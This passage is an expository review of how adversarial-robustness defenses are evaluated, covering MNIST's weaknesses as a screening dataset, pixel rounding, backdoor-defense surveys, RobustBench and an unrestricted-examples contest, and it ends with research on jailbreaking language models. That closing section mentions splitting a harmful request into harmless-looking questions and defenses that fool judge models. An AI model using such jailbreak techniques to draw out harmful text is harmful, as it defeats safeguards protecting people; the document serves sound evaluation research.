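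| Do not work on photographs | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a defense works once its MNIST result is known:

P(works | pass) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90) ≈ 0.15

P(works | fail) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90) ≈ 0.014

Passing the MNIST test raises the chance that a defense is good from 10% to only about 15%, while failing lowers it to about 1.4%. A researcher who used MNIST as a filter would avoid 365 tests on photographs but wrongly discard five of the 100 good defenses. That could be worthwhile if tests on photographs take a lot of time or computing power, but 540 of the 635 defenses that passed would still be bad.

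A more demanding dataset would make a pass more informative. If 95% of good defenses passed on it but only 10% of bad ones did, a pass would raise the chance that a defense is good to 51%. Reaching 51% with datasets like MNIST would take about five independent passes. The passes probably would not be independent, because a defense that rounds pixels would pass on every dataset with near-binary images.

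### When the example breaks down

The example assumes a strong attack. If the attack is so weak that 95% of good defenses and 95% of bad ones pass, neither a pass nor a failure changes the original 10%. Sabre appeared to pass on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 until Carlini corrected a bug in its evaluation, so testing on a second dataset did not reveal the problem.

The 60% is also an average over very different defenses. A defense that rounds pixels to two levels will almost certainly pass on MNIST whether or not it works on photographs, so a pass is almost no evidence that it does. Someone who knows how a defense works should instead use the pass rate for defenses of that kind.

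Researchers are less likely to submit a defense that failed on MNIST, so published defenses are a selected sample. If the 10% is for published defenses, it probably already reflects their success on MNIST, and a reader who raised it to 15% because of that success would be counting the same evidence twice.

The assumption that good defenses nearly always pass the easier test may be wrong too. Abad and colleagues tested backdoor defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Only Metasift worked well on ImageNet, where it reduced the attacks' success rate to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, its average clean accuracy was only 9% to 13%, depending on how much of the training data the attacker had altered. A researcher who used CIFAR-100 to screen defenses before testing them on ImageNet would have rejected Metasift.

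This result may reflect the defense's settings more than the defense. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings on every dataset, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defenses look worse than they are. A defense can also fail on ImageNet because it runs out of time. PDB was one of the best defenses on MNIST, where it kept clean accuracy at about 99% and the attacks' success rate below 10%, but it did not finish within the time limit on ImageNet.

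Defenses work to different degrees, although in the example they either work or don't. Adversarial training made the 2017 CIFAR-10 network far more robust than an undefended one, but far less robust than the MNIST network. Whether the defense counts as working depends on how robust the network needs to be for its intended use.

### Checking whether a dataset is too easy

The quickest way to check a dataset is to see whether a trivial method does as well on it as the proposed defense. On MNIST, the obvious trivial method is to round each pixel to black or white, and a new defense deserves credit only for the accuracy it adds beyond rounding under the same attack. Before training any robust network on a new dataset, researchers can count the pixels within ε of a rounding cutoff and measure how much accuracy on clean images remains after rounding.

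The 2019 guide recommends a related test, in which researchers remove the parts of a defense that are supposed to provide security and attack what remains. If it still looks robust, Carlini and colleagues suspect a faulty attack. On MNIST, a seemingly minor step such as rounding may also really protect the network, as it did in Sabre.

The details of the trivial method affect the result. *Evasion Attacks*, a teaching exercise from 2026, rounded attacked digits to 16 levels, which raised accuracy at ε = 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56%. Those levels are only 0.067 apart, so the attacker can still move a pixel by two levels. With only two levels, the attacker could have changed the rounded value of very few pixels. A student who tried that would probably have seen much higher accuracy, and could have mistaken rounding for a defense that works on any image.

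If some property of the data seems to help robustness, the next step is to change that property and keep the rest of the task the same. Ding and colleagues did this by blurring digits and saturating photographs. Carlini did it with less effort by changing the number of rounding levels in Sabre. If Sabre had stayed robust on digits with finer rounding, near-binary pixels would have been a poor explanation for its success.

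Adding another dataset helps only if it differs in the property suspected of affecting the results. Fashion-MNIST is therefore useful alongside MNIST because it has many gray pixels, but its outline-only version would mostly repeat the MNIST test. Abad and colleagues likewise advise researchers to prioritize the variety of datasets over their number.

Variety in datasets makes results hard to compare. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data and counted 61 datasets, 32 of which appeared in only one study. Twelve of the studies used a single dataset, which the review accepts when the application is narrow, such as fraud detection. By that reasoning, a test on digits alone could be enough for a machine that reads postal codes, and thresholding would be a legitimate part of its defense.

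### How later benchmarks chose their tasks

Several large comparisons have left MNIST out. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested eight models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) ranked 102 attacks using nine networks for the same two datasets. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, the same attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, so using photographs does not guarantee a good test.

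RobustBench has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench* that researchers had been testing new ℓ∞ attacks on the same two public networks for MNIST and the same two for CIFAR-10. The team thought two networks per dataset were too few and warned that some attacks might already be overfitted to them, so it collected many more models and tested them all in the same way.

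To make standard attacks reliable, RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs;
- those that behave randomly;
- those that run an optimization each time they classify an image.

Croce and colleagues know of no competitive defense that relies only on zero gradients. Their claim is reasonable for photographs, but on MNIST, rounding alone can compete with adversarial training. The ban on optimization would also exclude ABS and Defense-GAN, which search for the best matching digit. These rules would therefore suit an MNIST leaderboard poorly, because they would exclude some of the most interesting defenses for that dataset.

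MNIST is still used to test attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses, and tested it on both MNIST and photographs. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. It used the same settings on every dataset, so including MNIST helped to show that those settings also worked on images other than photographs.

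*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new task, telling birds from bicycles, for a contest in which attackers could submit any image. The paper gave three reasons for this choice: people can reliably label any image they are shown, ordinary machine learning can reach perfect accuracy on clean test images, and the task is still too hard to solve without machine learning.

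An attack would count only if the model confidently labeled a bird as a bicycle, or a bicycle as a bird, in an image that all the human judges agreed was clear. Models could decline to answer, but they had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. The first defense to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

Before the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks, on the new task and on a version of MNIST with only two digits. The table shows the first scores listed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the contest's code page. Each score is a model's accuracy when it may decline to answer on 20% of the images. SPSA is an ℓ∞ attack that does not need the network's gradients.

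| Task and network | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, adversarial training | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two digits, ordinary training | 100% | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Bird or bicycle, ordinary training | 99.5% | 45.2% | 12.8% | – |

Adversarial training gave no protection on the two-digit task. The failures under rotations and the Boundary Attack fit earlier results for MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The 0% under SPSA is harder to explain, since the 2017 challenge network kept 88% accuracy at ε = 0.3. The attack may have used a larger budget, or the organizers may have trained this baseline badly. Either way, using only two digits did not make the task easy to defend against more varied attacks.

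### How common MNIST still is

Surveys of neighboring fields suggest that MNIST remains common in research on adversarial examples, though nobody seems to have counted the recent papers that use it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) examined research on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries. CIFAR-10 was the most popular dataset, used in 38 papers, followed by MNIST in 21 and Fashion-MNIST in 18.

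Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025 and found that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet. In their conclusion, they describe the 73% as using only MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is a much stronger claim. The first version is more plausible because they also report that most of the defenses were tested on three datasets. Neither version gives a separate figure for MNIST, and because the 73% combines all eight years, it does not show whether MNIST is becoming less popular.

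Simple images can mislead people about attacks as well as defenses. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), which covers attacks that change very few pixels, found that most studies used unrealistic images and few used medical or biometric ones. According to the review, this may make the attacks look more effective than they are.

Some recent papers use MNIST for purposes that do not depend on results carrying over to photographs. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses two MNIST classes to check how well a theoretical bound tracks the accuracy a network loses under attack, and also runs experiments on larger datasets. *Evasion Attacks* uses MNIST to show students that PGD can reduce a network's accuracy from 98.63% to 0.41%. Verification researchers still use MNIST because exact answers can be computed for small networks.

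### What researchers have concluded about language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare a decade of research on small image changes with current work on the security of language models. They point out that progress on images was slow even though the problem was well defined. The attacker had a fixed budget, success meant a wrong label, and attackers could use gradients to find strong attacks. Their argument is about ℓp budgets in general, not MNIST specifically.

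Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful text, has none of these advantages. Harmful text has no formal definition, and the attacker can write anything. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people also found better attacks by hand than automated searches did.

Testing is also harder because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that a defense with a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. They recommend that every paper state whether it aims to improve real security or scientific understanding. They favor narrow, formal problems for scientific understanding, because researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving broader ones.

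Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

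Their account of the image problem may be too pessimistic. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by about 31 percentage points since the 2017 challenge. The problem is still far from solved, but researchers could measure this improvement only because they kept the dataset and perturbation limit fixed.

MNIST also shows a risk in the advice to study narrow problems. The 2017 challenge had a precise budget and a clear measure of success, yet the network did well largely because of a property of MNIST images that photographs lack. The same could happen with a toy problem that Rando and colleagues mention, in which a jailbreak can only add a fixed-length prefix to a request. A defense that deletes the prefix could solve this problem completely but would fail against an attacker who rewrote the request as a story.
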